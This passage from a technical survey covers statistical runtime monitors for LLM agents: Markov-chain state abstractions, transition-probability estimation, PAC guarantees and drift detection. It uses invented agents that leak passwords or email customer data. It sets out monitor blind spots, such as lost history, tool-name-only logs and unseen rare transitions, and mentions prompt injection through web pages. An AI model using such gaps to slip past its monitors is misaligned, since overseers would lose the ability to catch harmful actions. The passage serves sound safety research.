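(max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′)

Data exposure and tool power therefore never go down, while reversibility reflects the latest action. The first of twelve ordered rules to fit the state then determines its risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The table applies these rules to the customer-feedback run, assuming the database listing counts as internal data and the customers' emails as sensitive data.

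| Action | Data | Tool | Reversibility | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the customer database | internal | reading | full | safe |
| Read emails with personal details | sensitive | reading | full | mild |
| Save the material to a file | sensitive | writing files | full | mild |
| Send it by external email | sensitive | network | irreversible | violated |

With the running maximum, the monitor's state still reflects the sensitive emails when the agent calls the email tool, but it doesn't record the order of events. Suppose an agent emails a public newsletter, then reads a customer file, and then permanently deletes a scratch file. Its most sensitive data is now "sensitive", its most powerful tool is "network", and its latest action is irreversible. The rules label this run a violation, although no customer data has left the machine.

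Grouping the 60 states into five risk levels loses further information. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimate transition probabilities only between these levels, because 2,375 recorded transitions are too few for a reliable table of 60 states. The mild level includes both an agent that has read sensitive data but used no powerful tool and an agent that has used the network but seen only internal data. The first could leak sensitive data by sending one email, while the second would have to read sensitive data before it could do the same.

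### Conditions learned from the logs

In AgentGuard, the developer had to define the states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning them from traces instead. Before and after each tool call, the software records variables such as how many files the agent has written or whether the tests have passed. The developer still has to select these variables. An algorithm then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about them, and each leaf is an abstract state.

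At each branch, the algorithm picks the question that tells it most about which tool the agent will call next. It measures this by information gain, which is the reduction in entropy. Entropy is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Take 100 invented snapshots of an agent that reads and writes files:

| Snapshots | Next call reads | Next call writes | Entropy |
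|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.97 bits |
| 50 with no file written so far | 45 | 5 | 0.47 bits |
| 50 with at least one file written | 15 | 35 | 0.88 bits |

The average entropy after the split is 0.675 bits, so the question "has the agent written a file?" reduces entropy by about 0.30 bits. If no other question reduces it more, this one becomes the first branch. A snapshot with three written files then goes to the right-hand side of the tree, where further questions may divide the snapshots again. The algorithm stops when the best remaining question would reduce entropy by less than a set minimum.

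Koohestani and colleagues tried this on a simple file-handling agent. They generated 1,000 normal traces by randomising file operations, learned a model from them, and tested it on 1,000 traces with planted anomalies, including very long or short runs, lopsided ratios of reading to writing, and malformed file paths. The monitor raised an alarm when a run was too improbable under the learned model. It detected the anomalies in length and ratio but also raised many false alarms about ratios. Koohestani and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates, and randomised file operations are much simpler than the behaviour of a language model working on a task.

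They attribute the false alarms to abstract states that cover too many different situations. They plan to fix this with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the "CEGAR" in the name. When the model checker finds a path to failure, the software would check whether any recorded run had followed it. If none had, the path might exist only because one abstract state had merged unlike situations, and the software would split that state with a new question. The prototype did not yet include this refinement loop, so the trial tested only the initial tree.

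A refined tree might still omit distinctions that matter for safety, because a good predictor of the next tool call can be a poor guide to harm. Suppose an agent sends an email equally often after reading a public web page and after reading the payroll. The question "has it read the payroll?" then has an information gain of zero, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing it. Dhodapkar and Pishori similarly found that removing data exposure from their state raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 74.0% to 80.9%, but they kept it because the monitor needs it to distinguish harmless actions from dangerous ones. Koohestani and colleagues mention the alternative of choosing questions by how well they predict whether the run later violates a safety property. This would target the right distinction, but it requires labelled traces with enough violations to learn from.

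Another option is to have a language model read raw traces and propose categories for the agent's actions and observations, as in *ATLAS* (2026). *ATLAS* then learns a Markov chain over pairs of action and observation categories. This saves the designer work, but the states depend on which differences the language model treats as important.

### One state per last activity

The simplest of these methods keeps only the latest activity. Cho and colleagues convert each message in a trace into an activity, usually the name of the tool that the agent called, and merge all points in all traces that follow the same activity. Consider the trace

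user → search → edit → search → execute

The two searches become one state, so the model has five states: start, user, search, edit and execute. In this trace, the agent goes once from search to edit and once from search to execute, so each transition has a probability of one half. Counts from more traces are added to these. A set of A activities always produces A + 1 states, and the models for the twelve public datasets that Cho and colleagues used had between 7 and 43 states. Building the model took at most about a tenth of a second on the four datasets they timed.

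The method needs almost no design work, and the resulting models capture the order of activities. They rejected at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled activities on the seven datasets for which Cho and colleagues report separate figures. However, the states retain too little history for safety monitoring. Just before the customer-feedback agent sends its email, its state is "save file", as it would be if the file contained a public press release. A final clean-up step also removes any transition that occurred only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state. This makes sense for describing typical behaviour, but for a safety monitor, the single run in which the agent went from reading passwords to sending an email may be the most important one to catch.

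### Testing whether the states remember enough

All these models rely on the Markov property, which means that once we know the current abstract state, knowing earlier states doesn't help us predict the next one. A designer can test whether a given set of states captures enough history for this to hold.

One way to test a state is to divide the visits to it by what came before. In the password example, suppose the agent leaked a secret in 20 of 100 steps taken just after it had read one, but in only 5 of 100 steps taken later. If the Holding state contained everything relevant, the two rates would differ only by chance, and a chi-squared test puts the probability of a difference at least this large at about 1 in 750. The state should therefore record how recently the agent read the secret.

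Dhodapkar and Pishori ran a test of this kind on their five risk levels and compared models with different amounts of memory. A first-order model predicts the next level from the current one, a second-order model from the two most recent levels, and a third-order model from the three most recent.

| Model | Correct predictions of the next level |
|---|---|
| First order | 75.3% |
| Second order | 81.6% |
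| Third order | 83.6% |

The chi-squared test rejected the first-order Markov property (p < 0.001). Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the first-order model anyway, because a monitor with second-order memory performed identically on the test runs. Both versions detected 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs.

That result is weaker evidence about memory than it seems, because the type of task alone gives the same score. A monitor that flags every communication and data-handling run and no technical run would catch 180 of the 186 violations across all 357 traces and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori drew their 72 test runs in the same proportions, so this monitor should catch 36 of the 38 violations in the test (94.7%) and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). The chain may have contributed only the timing of the alarm in this test, and a second step of memory had little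 room to improve the result.

Task type also reveals a larger failure of the Markov property than the comparison of orders does. In the pooled chain, an agent has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps from the mild level, but only a 29.5% chance from the supposedly more serious critical level. The mild level occurs disproportionately in communication runs, all of which ended in a violation. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain for each type of task, the five-step risk at the mild level was 85.1% for research and communication but below 5% for technical work. Using separate chains amounts to adding the task type to the state, so the monitor must identify the type correctly at the start of a run. If it mistakes a communication task for system administration, it will miss violations.

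Cho and colleagues measured the same kind of dependence as entropy. The figures give the remaining uncertainty about the next activity, in bits, when the model knows none, one, two or three of the preceding activities:

| Traces | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

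The last activity removes more than half of the uncertainty in all three datasets. For SWE-agent, the one before it removes another quarter of what remains, so a chain with one state per activity loses some useful information. (More context can't increase the true uncertainty, so the small rise for Mind2Web probably comes from estimation error.)

A chain with a longer memory nearly always fits the training data better, partly because it has more parameters. With five states, a first-order chain has up to 20 free probabilities and a second-order chain up to 100. To correct for this, the Akaike information criterion favors the larger model only if its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is higher by more than the number of added parameters, which is 80 here. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses this criterion and a second check, which compares how long held-out runs take to succeed with the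 chain's prediction. The chains passed the second check in all seven test settings, but those were controlled simulations, and the paper leaves raw traces from the standard agent benchmarks to future work.

Tests of this kind can miss dependence on earlier events. If an agent read a password twenty calls ago, a comparison of first- and second-order models may not detect its effect, because these models use only the last one or two states. A designer who suspects that a particular fact matters should divide the visits to a state by that fact directly, as Dhodapkar and Pishori did with the type of task.

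Baheri and Wei assume less about the agent because their model separates the agent's choice of action from the outcome. They assume that the next abstract state depends only on the current one and the chosen action, but the agent may use its whole history to choose. This assumption is easier to defend, since a file system deletes a file in the same way whatever the agent's reasoning was. A plain Markov chain requires the further assumption that the agent's choices depend only on the current abstract state.

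They also calculate how much the bound on the risk must increase if the assumption is slightly wrong. Let η be the most that two histories with the same current state and action can differ in their next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. Over T steps, the bound must increase by up to Tη/2. Suppose the chance of a leak on the next step is 0.10 after one history and 0.12 after another. The chance of no leak also differs by 0.02, so η is 0.04, and over ten steps the bound rises by up to 0.20. Even a small difference at each step can therefore make the bound too loose for a strict safety limit.

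### Why every agent in SafetyDrift "eventually" fails

Dhodapkar and Pishori's claim that every unsupervised agent eventually violates safety also depends on the choice of states, because their chain has no state for a finished task. In their estimated chain, an agent at the critical level stays there with probability 0.93 and moves to "violated" with probability 0.07. Since it can't leave the critical level any other way, its probability of avoiding a violation for n steps is 0.93ⁿ, which approaches zero. It is 70% after five steps, about 3% after fifty and below 0.1% after a hundred.

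If the 0.07 were one in a million, the eventual probability of a violation would still be 1, but the violation would take longer on average. The result also holds if risk can go down again, because it applies to any finite chain in which "violated" is the only absorbing state and the agent can reach it from every other state.

The result changes if the chain has a second exit for finishing the task. Suppose an agent at the critical level finishes its task with probability 0.10 per step and violates safety with probability 0.07. Its chance of ever committing a violation from there is then 0.07/0.17, or about 41%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* builds its chains this way, with success and failure as separate absorbing states, and estimates the probabilities of both exits from how recorded runs ended. Baheri and Wei also include a safe absorbing state, which the agent enters when it stops and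 hands control to a person.

The omission matters at realistic run lengths. Under the published transition probabilities, an agent that starts at the safe level takes about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, but the recorded runs averaged 8.3 steps. Many agents would therefore finish before reaching the modelled violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that agents in practice complete their tasks and stop, and that the claim applies to agents that run indefinitely. Even for those agents, the claim assumes that probabilities estimated from runs of at most 25 steps never change.

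### ProbGuard without its predicates

Writing predicates takes expertise, so it would be useful to know how much ProbGuard depends on them. Cho and colleagues reimplemented its method for five datasets that had no predicates, using the agent's latest activity as the state. They marked the activities most typical of failed runs as unsafe, calculated the probability of reaching one of them, and scored each run by the highest probability along the way. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each dataset and reported the best one.

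They compared this with their own classifier using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | ProbGuard's method, no written predicates | Cho and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, telecom | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| Customer service, airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| Customer service, retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
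| SWE-agent | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | 0.525 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.641 | 0.817 |

A run counted as "bad" here if the agent failed its task, whether or not it did anything unsafe. An agent that leaked a password while fixing a bug would count as a success, and one that stopped to avoid the leak would count as a failure. Cho and colleagues' classifier scored 0.894 on ATBench, a dataset with safety labels, but they left that dataset out of the comparison with ProbGuard. They were also comparing ProbGuard with their own method, although they favored ProbGuard by choosing the best of its 20 settings.

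Both methods used activities as states, so the gap doesn't show that one set of states is better. Cho and colleagues' classifier had additional information, including message lengths and error rates, and learned from labelled outcomes how to weigh it. Much of the advantage seems to come from that training. On SWE-agent, a simple classifier scored 0.793 using only the sequence of activities and 0.813 using features organised by state, while ProbGuard's method scored 0.683.

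The experiment suggests that reachability calculated over tool names alone predicts failure poorly. It doesn't show how ProbGuard would perform on these agents if its predicates described real hazards. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that such predicates account for ProbGuard's strength in the household and driving tests.

### What tool calls leave out

An agent that removes every name from a customer report before emailing it makes the same tool calls as one that sends the raw data. Dhodapkar and Pishori's classifier can't distinguish the two, and it assigns the same risk to every use of the command line, whether the agent lists a folder or erases it. If the monitor records only the tool's name, no choice of states can separate these cases.

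The test can't show how often this leads to mistakes, because the same kind of classification produced both the monitor's states and the violation labels. If an agent redacted an email properly but the classifier still recorded a leak, the test would count the monitor's prediction of a leak as correct.

Logs may lack other facts that a state needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined recorded attacks from two agent-security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, and found that the recordings largely omit approvals, timestamps and changes of state. A rule such as "get approval before transferring money" can't be checked without a record of the approval. Without such records, the study's general ordering rules in effect only checked for risky types of action, and a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

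A designer can add a predicate such as "the outgoing message contains personal data" and have a text scanner or language model evaluate it before the agent sends anything. Dhodapkar and Pishori expect a classifier that reads the content to solve the redaction problem, but at a significantly higher cost. The classifier's mistakes would also affect the monitor. If the scanner misses a password in an attachment, the monitor places the agent in Clean instead of Holding and reports a 10% chance of a leak instead of the 20% its model gives for Holding.

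## Estimating transition probabilities from traces

Once a monitor can sort every recorded step into an abstract state, the designer can count how often the agent moved from each state to each other state and turn the counts into probabilities. This is easy for common transitions, but those that matter most for safety, such as Holding to Leaked, are often rare, and a small set of traces may contain none of them.

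### Frequency estimates

Let n_i be the number of recorded steps that start in state i, and n_ij the number of those that lead to state j. The frequency estimate of the transition probability is

p̂_ij = n_ij / n_i

The estimated transition probabilities are those under which the recorded traces are most likely. Suppose the traces contain 100 steps from the state Holding: the agent stayed there in 50, leaked in 10 and finished in 40. If these outcomes have probabilities p, q and r, the likelihood of the steps is p⁵⁰ · q¹⁰ · r⁴⁰. Given that p + q + r = 1, the likelihood is largest when 50/p = 10/q = 40/r. The probabilities are then proportional to the counts, so p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and r = 0.4.

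Any transition probability estimated from traces has a margin of error. For example, ProbGuard's 17% estimate for turning the stove on comes from 184 steps, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 23%.

The frequency estimate gives probability zero to any transition that never occurs in the traces. Suppose the traces contain only 20 steps from Holding, and the agent stayed in Holding on 11 of them, finished on 9 and never leaked. Even if the true leak probability were 0.1 per step, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no leak in 20 steps. The learned chain would then give a leak probability of zero from every state except Leaked itself, and the monitor would never warn about a leak.

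### Laplace smoothing

Laplace smoothing avoids these zeros by adding a small number α to every count:

p̂_ij = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i · α)

Here k_i is the number of admissible transitions out of state i, meaning those the designer considers possible. Inadmissible transitions get a probability of zero. Wang, Wei and colleagues use this formula with α = 1 in ProbGuard's household monitor.

With three admissible transitions and α = 1, the 20 steps from Holding give probabilities of 12/23 for staying, 10/23 for finishing and 1/23 for leaking. The probability of an eventual leak from Holding is then 1/11, or about 9%. With α = 0.1 it would be about 1%. The traces contain no leaks, so the difference comes entirely from the designer's choice of α.

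The list of admissible transitions matters just as much. Suppose a model has 32 states, and the 20 recorded steps from one of them led to only two states. If the designer allowed all 32 transitions from that state, smoothing with α = 1 would assign 58% of the probability to the 30 that never occurred. A shorter list prevents this, but wrongly excluding a transition does more harm than failing to observe one, because ProbGuard's formula gives an excluded transition zero probability even if it appears in the traces.

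In Bayesian terms, smoothing gives the mean of the posterior distribution if the designer starts from a symmetric Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. With α = 1, the prior treats all such sets as equally plausible. The posterior also shows how uncertain the estimate is. For example, after 20 steps without a leak, there is a 95% chance that the leak probability is below 0.13 per step.

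A designer with earlier evidence can start from unequal counts. If a previous version of the agent leaked in 10 of 100 steps, stayed in 50 and finished in 40, the designer might weight this evidence by a tenth and start with counts of 1, 5 and 4. Adding the 20 new steps gives an eventual leak probability of 1/14, or about 7%. To choose the weight, the designer must again make a judgement, here about how similar the two versions are.

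### Ruling out rare transitions

If a transition has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n visits to its starting state is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest probability that the data leave plausible at 95% confidence. It is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A designer who wants to rule out a transition that occurs once in a thousand steps therefore needs about 3,000 visits without seeing it.

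These are visits to one particular state, and collecting them can take many more runs than visits. In the password example, half of all runs reach Holding and spend an average of two steps there, so 3,000 runs give about 3,000 visits. If only one run in a hundred reached Holding, collecting that many visits would take 150,000 runs. With 30 runs of the original example, the designer could expect about 30 visits, too few to rule out a leak probability of up to 10% per step.

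A better estimation method can't remove this limit. For chains that run forever and keep returning to all their states, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) proved in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* that the number of observations needed to learn the chain from one long run necessarily depends on how rare its rarest state is.

### A guarantee for one property

A PAC guarantee states how far an estimate may be from the truth, and how often it may be further off than that. For a true probability γ and an estimate γ̂, it has the form

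Pr(|γ − γ̂| > ε) ≤ δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence.

Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020) derived guarantees of this kind for learned chains in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*. Their simplest result concerns the probability that a system fails before it returns to its initial state. This applies to an agent if each finished run counts as a return. They proved that if the chain's transition probabilities are estimated from observed frequencies, its failure probability from the initial state is exactly the share of recorded runs that failed.

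Take four runs of the password agent:

- Clean → Holding → Leaked
- Clean → Holding → Finished
- Clean → Finished
- Clean → Clean → Finished

Of the five steps from Clean, two lead to Holding, two to Finished and one back to Clean. Of the two steps from Holding, one leads to Leaked. The earlier formula for the leak probability, a/(a + d) × b/(b + c), gives 0.4/0.8 × 0.5/1 = 0.25, which matches the one leak in four runs.

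The chain therefore needs no more runs than a simple count of failures. Bazille and colleagues use a bound that requires fewer runs when the probability is far from one half:

n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) · [1/4 − (|1/2 − γ̂| − 2ε/3)²]

For the password agent's 10% leak probability, this gives 103 runs for a margin of ten percentage points and about 7,000 for one point. The simpler Chernoff–Hoeffding bound would require 185 and about 18,400 runs.

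However, the guarantee covers only the initial state. Bazille and colleagues point out that the match between the chain and the observed share of failures doesn't hold in general for other states. A runtime monitor needs estimates for whichever state the agent is in, and the agent may have reached some of those states in only a few recorded runs.

### A guarantee for all properties

Bazille and colleagues also give a bound that holds for all properties in computation tree logic (CTL) at once, including properties that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. CTL resembles PCTL, but its formulas state that something holds on all paths or on at least one, instead of using probability thresholds. PCTL can't have such a guarantee, because an arbitrarily small error can flip the truth of a condition such as "the leak probability is at least 0.1". Bazille and colleagues also prove that no learning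 method can cover all formulas of linear temporal logic, which describes patterns along single paths, because even a tiny error in one transition produces a large error in some of them.

The CTL guarantee requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It uses Laplace smoothing, with α chosen separately for each state so that smoothing adds at most a tenth to the allowed estimation error. Covering all CTL properties also takes more data than covering one. In tests with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it took roughly three to eight times as many observed steps for four of the five systems. The fifth system, a model of nine components that fail and get repaired, took 1.87 million steps instead of about 1,400. Some CTL properties concern what happens after all nine components have failed, so the learner has to observe that extremely rare state many times.

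### How small errors grow

Bounding the error in each transition isn't enough, because a small error can have a large effect if the agent stays in a state for a long time. Compare the original Holding state with a slow version in which the agent usually stays for about a thousand steps:

| | Stay | Leak | Finish | Eventual leak probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
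| Original, 0.0001 moved from finish to leak | 0.5 | 0.1001 | 0.3999 | 0.2002 |
| Slow | 0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.20 |
| Slow, 0.0001 moved from finish to leak | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.30 |

The same error of one in ten thousand is negligible in the original chain, but it raises the slow chain's leak probability from 20% to 30% because it applies about a thousand times before the run ends.

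Bazille and colleagues measure this effect with a conditioning number. For a given target, such as Leaked, consider the states from which the chain may or may not reach it. Let ℓ be the smallest number of steps within which the chain has some chance of leaving this undecided group from every state in it, and let C be the lowest of those chances. If the errors in the probabilities out of any one state add up to at most η, the error in the probability of reaching the target is at most

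ℓ · η / C

The conditioning number B is the largest value of ℓ/C over all targets. It is 5 for the original password chain and 1,000 for the slow one. For the slow chain, η is 0.0002 because one probability rises by 0.0001 and another falls by the same amount. The error bound is therefore 0.2, twice the actual change of 0.1.

The number of observations that the CTL guarantee requires grows with the square of B. For the slow chain, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 67 million visits to Holding. Estimating only the leak probability from Holding would take far fewer, because that probability depends only on how departures from Holding divide between Leaked and Finished. The single-property bound requires 145 departures, or about 145,000 steps.

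Logging a step only when the abstract state changes can improve some monitors. The slow Holding state then has a 0.2 probability of leaking, a 0.8 probability of finishing and no probability of staying. The eventual leak probability is unchanged, and the long wait no longer magnifies errors. However, the model no longer represents how long each state lasts, so this doesn't work for rules with deadlines.

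### ProbGuard's sample sizes

Wang, Wei and colleagues calculated how many traces ProbGuard would need for these guarantees at ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence:

| | Household agent | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning number with Laplace smoothing | 1.0 to 481 | 10 million to 100 million |
| Guarantee used for the calculation | all CTL properties | one property |
| Estimation method | Laplace smoothing | frequency |
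| Traces required | 530 to 100,000 | 185 to 1,016 |
| Traces used in the experiments | 30 per task | 30 per scenario |

The car's conditioning number is high because its abstract state rarely changes between control cycles. It stays the same with a probability above 99.9%, and some transitions between states have a probability below one in 100,000. The CTL guarantee would require an impractical amount of data, so Wang, Wei and colleagues used the weaker guarantee.

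Frequency estimation treats unseen transitions as impossible. Ruling out a transition with a probability of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 visits to its starting state. At ten control cycles per second, this is more than eight hours of driving in that one state.

The experiments used far fewer traces than even the weaker guarantee requires, so ProbGuard's reported results have no PAC guarantee. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether the monitor gives useful warnings with a realistic amount of data. The monitor can do this without precise probabilities, as long as dangerous states get clearly higher risk estimates than harmless ones.

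The estimated probabilities are quite uncertain. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, 30 traces guarantee an estimate for a single property to within only about 25 percentage points. That bound is conservative, but a standard interval is also wide. In Wang, Wei and colleagues' illustration of the stove rule, the monitor intervenes because the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9. If that estimate had come from 30 runs, about 26 of them safe, the 95% interval would run from about 0.70 to 0.95, so the data couldn't show whether the true probability was above or below the threshold.

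Even with 100,000 traces, the guarantees assume that the abstract states satisfy the Markov property, and they apply only to the mix of tasks used to collect the traces. ProbGuard's algorithm samples inputs uniformly by default, so a household that gives its agent mostly cooking tasks may see different transition probabilities.

### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a tool that learns a chain from traces and reports how uncertain each estimate is. It describes every step by a list of features, such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps into states. If a run was cut off before it reached success or failure, TraceToChain counts the transitions it recorded but doesn't add one to either outcome.

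The tool estimates the transition probabilities by Laplace smoothing with α = 1, treating every transition between states, and from every state to success or failure, as possible. It then calculates two kinds of 95% interval. One comes from the Dirichlet posterior and treats each step as a separate observation. The other is a bootstrap interval, which the tool calculates by repeatedly resampling whole traces and estimating the chain again.

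In example chains representing seven agent designs, the median interval width was about 0.11 for transitions between states, and the widest interval spanned 0.34. In one chain, the probability of succeeding directly after a retry was 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092. Intervals this wide are of little use to an operator trying to tell a 1% leak probability from a 5% one.

The two kinds of interval typically differed by only about 0.01, as expected for synthetic traces generated by Markov chains, where steps from the same state are independent draws. With real agents, steps in the same run may share a cause, such as a misread instruction. The bootstrap interval can reflect this dependence because it resamples whole runs, so a large gap between the two intervals would suggest that the Markov assumption is wrong.

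TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both the Akaike check for longer memory and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions of times to success. Both tests are necessary. On each of 15 sets of traces from a process with second-order memory, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accepted a first-order chain that the Akaike check rejected.

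Passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives little information about the probability of failure, because the test uses only runs that succeeded. For example, two agents might each have one working state, which they leave with probability 0.1 per step. If half of one agent's exits are failures and a tenth of the other's are, their failure probabilities are 50% and 10%, but their successful runs have the same distribution of lengths, so the test can't distinguish them.

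*Measuring the Unmeasurable* does include a comparison that would detect this difference. For each of the seven designs, TraceToChain learned a chain from 200 synthetic traces. The study then compared the share of runs that the chain predicted would succeed by each step with the share that had done so in 200 other traces. The largest gap was 5.3 percentage points. This is a good result, but the traces were generated from Markov chains, and the comparison isn't part of the tool's acceptance rule.

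"Failure" here also means that the agent failed its task. A safety monitor would need a separate absorbing state for violations. Violations are likely to be rarer than task failures, which would make their probability harder to estimate.

### Learning a chain or counting outcomes

An operator who only wants to know how often an agent leaks data could run it many times and count the leaks. In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) tested whether learning a Markov chain gives a more accurate answer. They compared two learning algorithms with direct counting on standard benchmark models, giving each method the same time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Direct counting was significantly more accurate.

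The learned chains were accurate for small systems, such as random models with eight states, but some results for larger systems were far off. In a protocol for electing a leader among several computers, the true probability of success jumped at certain numbers of rounds, while the learned chain's estimate rose smoothly. The learned chains also gave rare events a probability of zero, and direct counting was ineffective for these events too.

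The comparison doesn't transfer directly to agent monitors. The learning algorithms had to work out the states as well as the probabilities, whereas a monitor such as ProbGuard starts with states defined by a designer. The benchmark systems also took little computation to simulate, so direct counting could use very many runs. Runs of a language-model agent are expensive, so it is more relevant to compare the methods on the same number of runs. Bazille and colleagues showed that, with the same runs, the learned chain and direct counting give exactly the same estimate of the failure probability from the initial state, if the chain uses frequency estimates.

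Learning was more useful where repeated runs were impractical. Wang, Sun and colleagues learned chains from one long recording of a water purification system and tested them on a recording from another day. For three sensors, the chains assigned the next observed reading an average probability above 0.97.

*Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016) is more favourable. They found that a learned model smooths out some noise in the data, which can prevent overfitting but sometimes makes the results less accurate than direct counting. A learned model also took much less time per question when they asked many questions about the same system.

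A chain's main advantage for a monitor is that it can combine evidence from different runs. Suppose 4 of 200 recorded runs open a payroll folder before reading a password, and none of the 4 leaks it. Another 96 runs read a password without opening the folder, and 20 of them leak it. For an agent that has just opened the folder, direct counting gives a leak probability of 0 out of 4, which is too few runs to be useful. A chain sends both groups through the same Holding state and gives a probability of 20 out of 100. This estimate is better if agents that opened the payroll folder handle passwords like the others, but misleading if they are more careful.

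## Updating the model and detecting change

A transition probability learned from traces describes the agent as it was when it produced them. Suppose the password agent leaked a secret in 10 of 100 steps from Holding last month. The estimate of 0.1 is useful today only if the agent still handles passwords the same way. Drift is any change that makes the learned model out of date.

### What can change

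One cause of drift is a new version of the underlying language model, which the operator may not know about. Weyns and colleagues note that the owner of one component may change it without notifying whoever runs the whole system. This can happen when an agent calls a language model over the internet and the provider updates the model under the same name.

Koohestani and colleagues also name changes to prompts, tools and environments. A new prompt usually doesn't change which states the model needs, but a new tool may. For example, if the agent gains a chat tool that can reach people outside the company, the chain may have no transition for a leak through that tool. The designer then has to revise the states before new estimates are useful.

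A change in the mix of tasks can change the overall violation rate even if the agent behaves the same on each kind of task. By Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels, 3% of code-debugging runs and 100% of research and communication runs ended in a violation. If an agent did only these two kinds of work, and research and communication grew from a tenth of its tasks to half, its overall violation rate would rise from about 13% to about 52%. Using a separate chain for each kind of task avoids this problem but leaves less data for each chain.

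An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. This may change the agent's behaviour for the rest of a single run, but one run barely affects an average over hundreds, so updating the model is a poor defence against such attacks.

Operators know when they change the agent themselves, so they can restart the counts at that point and keep the old ones as weak prior evidence. They can also run the new version on test tasks before release, which assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. The monitor has to detect other changes from the traces.

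### KAMI's estimator

In the tele-assistance example, the controller raised its estimate of the alarm service's failure rate from 0.04 to 0.05 after observing more failures. *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation* (Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2009) describes KAMI, a framework that uses a Bayesian estimator to make such updates.

The designer supplies an initial guess p₀ for a transition probability and a weight n₀, the number of imaginary observations that the guess is worth. If the system has since left state i a total of n_i times, n_ij of them to state j, the new estimate is

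p̂_ij = (n₀ · p₀ + n_ij) / (n₀ + n_i)

For example, the designer might guess a failure rate of 0.04 and give it the weight of 200 calls. If 7 of the next 100 calls fail, the estimate becomes (8 + 7)/300 = 0.05.

Epifani and colleagues tested the approach in numerical simulations of a program built from web services. They report that the updated model can detect or predict violations of requirements.

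Sometimes an operator knows how often whole runs fail but not yet how often each step goes wrong. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) describes EPIK, a method that uses closed-form expressions to derive prior knowledge about unknown transition parameters. Suppose tests of a new version of the password agent show that 15% of runs leak a secret, and that half of all runs still read one. By the agent's formula, the probability of a leak after reading a secret must be about 0.30, so the designer can start from that value instead of the old 0.20.

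The formula gives every observation the same weight, however old it is. This is right for a system that never changes, because the estimate keeps getting more precise. If the system does change, the estimate adjusts slowly, because it still includes all the observations from before the change.

### Windows and ageing

Suppose the password agent has taken 1,000 steps from Holding and leaked in 100 of them. Its leak rate then doubles to 0.2 per step, while its rate of finishing falls from 0.4 to 0.3. After another 100 steps, with 20 leaks, the pooled estimate of the leak rate is 120/1,100, or 0.109. The estimate would reach 0.19 after 9,000 steps at the new rate.

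This delay affects the monitor's decisions. The true probability of an eventual leak from Holding is now 0.40, but the pooled counts give 0.22. The monitor therefore computes a 0.78 probability of staying safe and does not intervene, even though the true probability is 0.60, which is below the safety threshold of 0.7.

An alternative is to use only the most recent observations. A window of the last 100 steps gives an estimate of about 0.2, with a margin of error of 0.08 at 95% confidence. A longer window gives a more precise estimate but takes longer to reflect a change.

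Ageing replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. For example, the monitor can multiply the weight of every earlier observation by 0.99 whenever a new one arrives, so that an observation from 100 steps ago counts for about a third as much as the latest. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, credit a 2014 method by Calinescu, Rafiq and others with assigning ages to observations in this spirit. The table shows the average estimate for the password agent at various times after the change:

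| Observations used | After 25 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | Eventual margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.133 | keeps shrinking |
| Last 400 | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.04 |
| Last 100 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.08 |
| All, with 1% ageing per step | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.06 |

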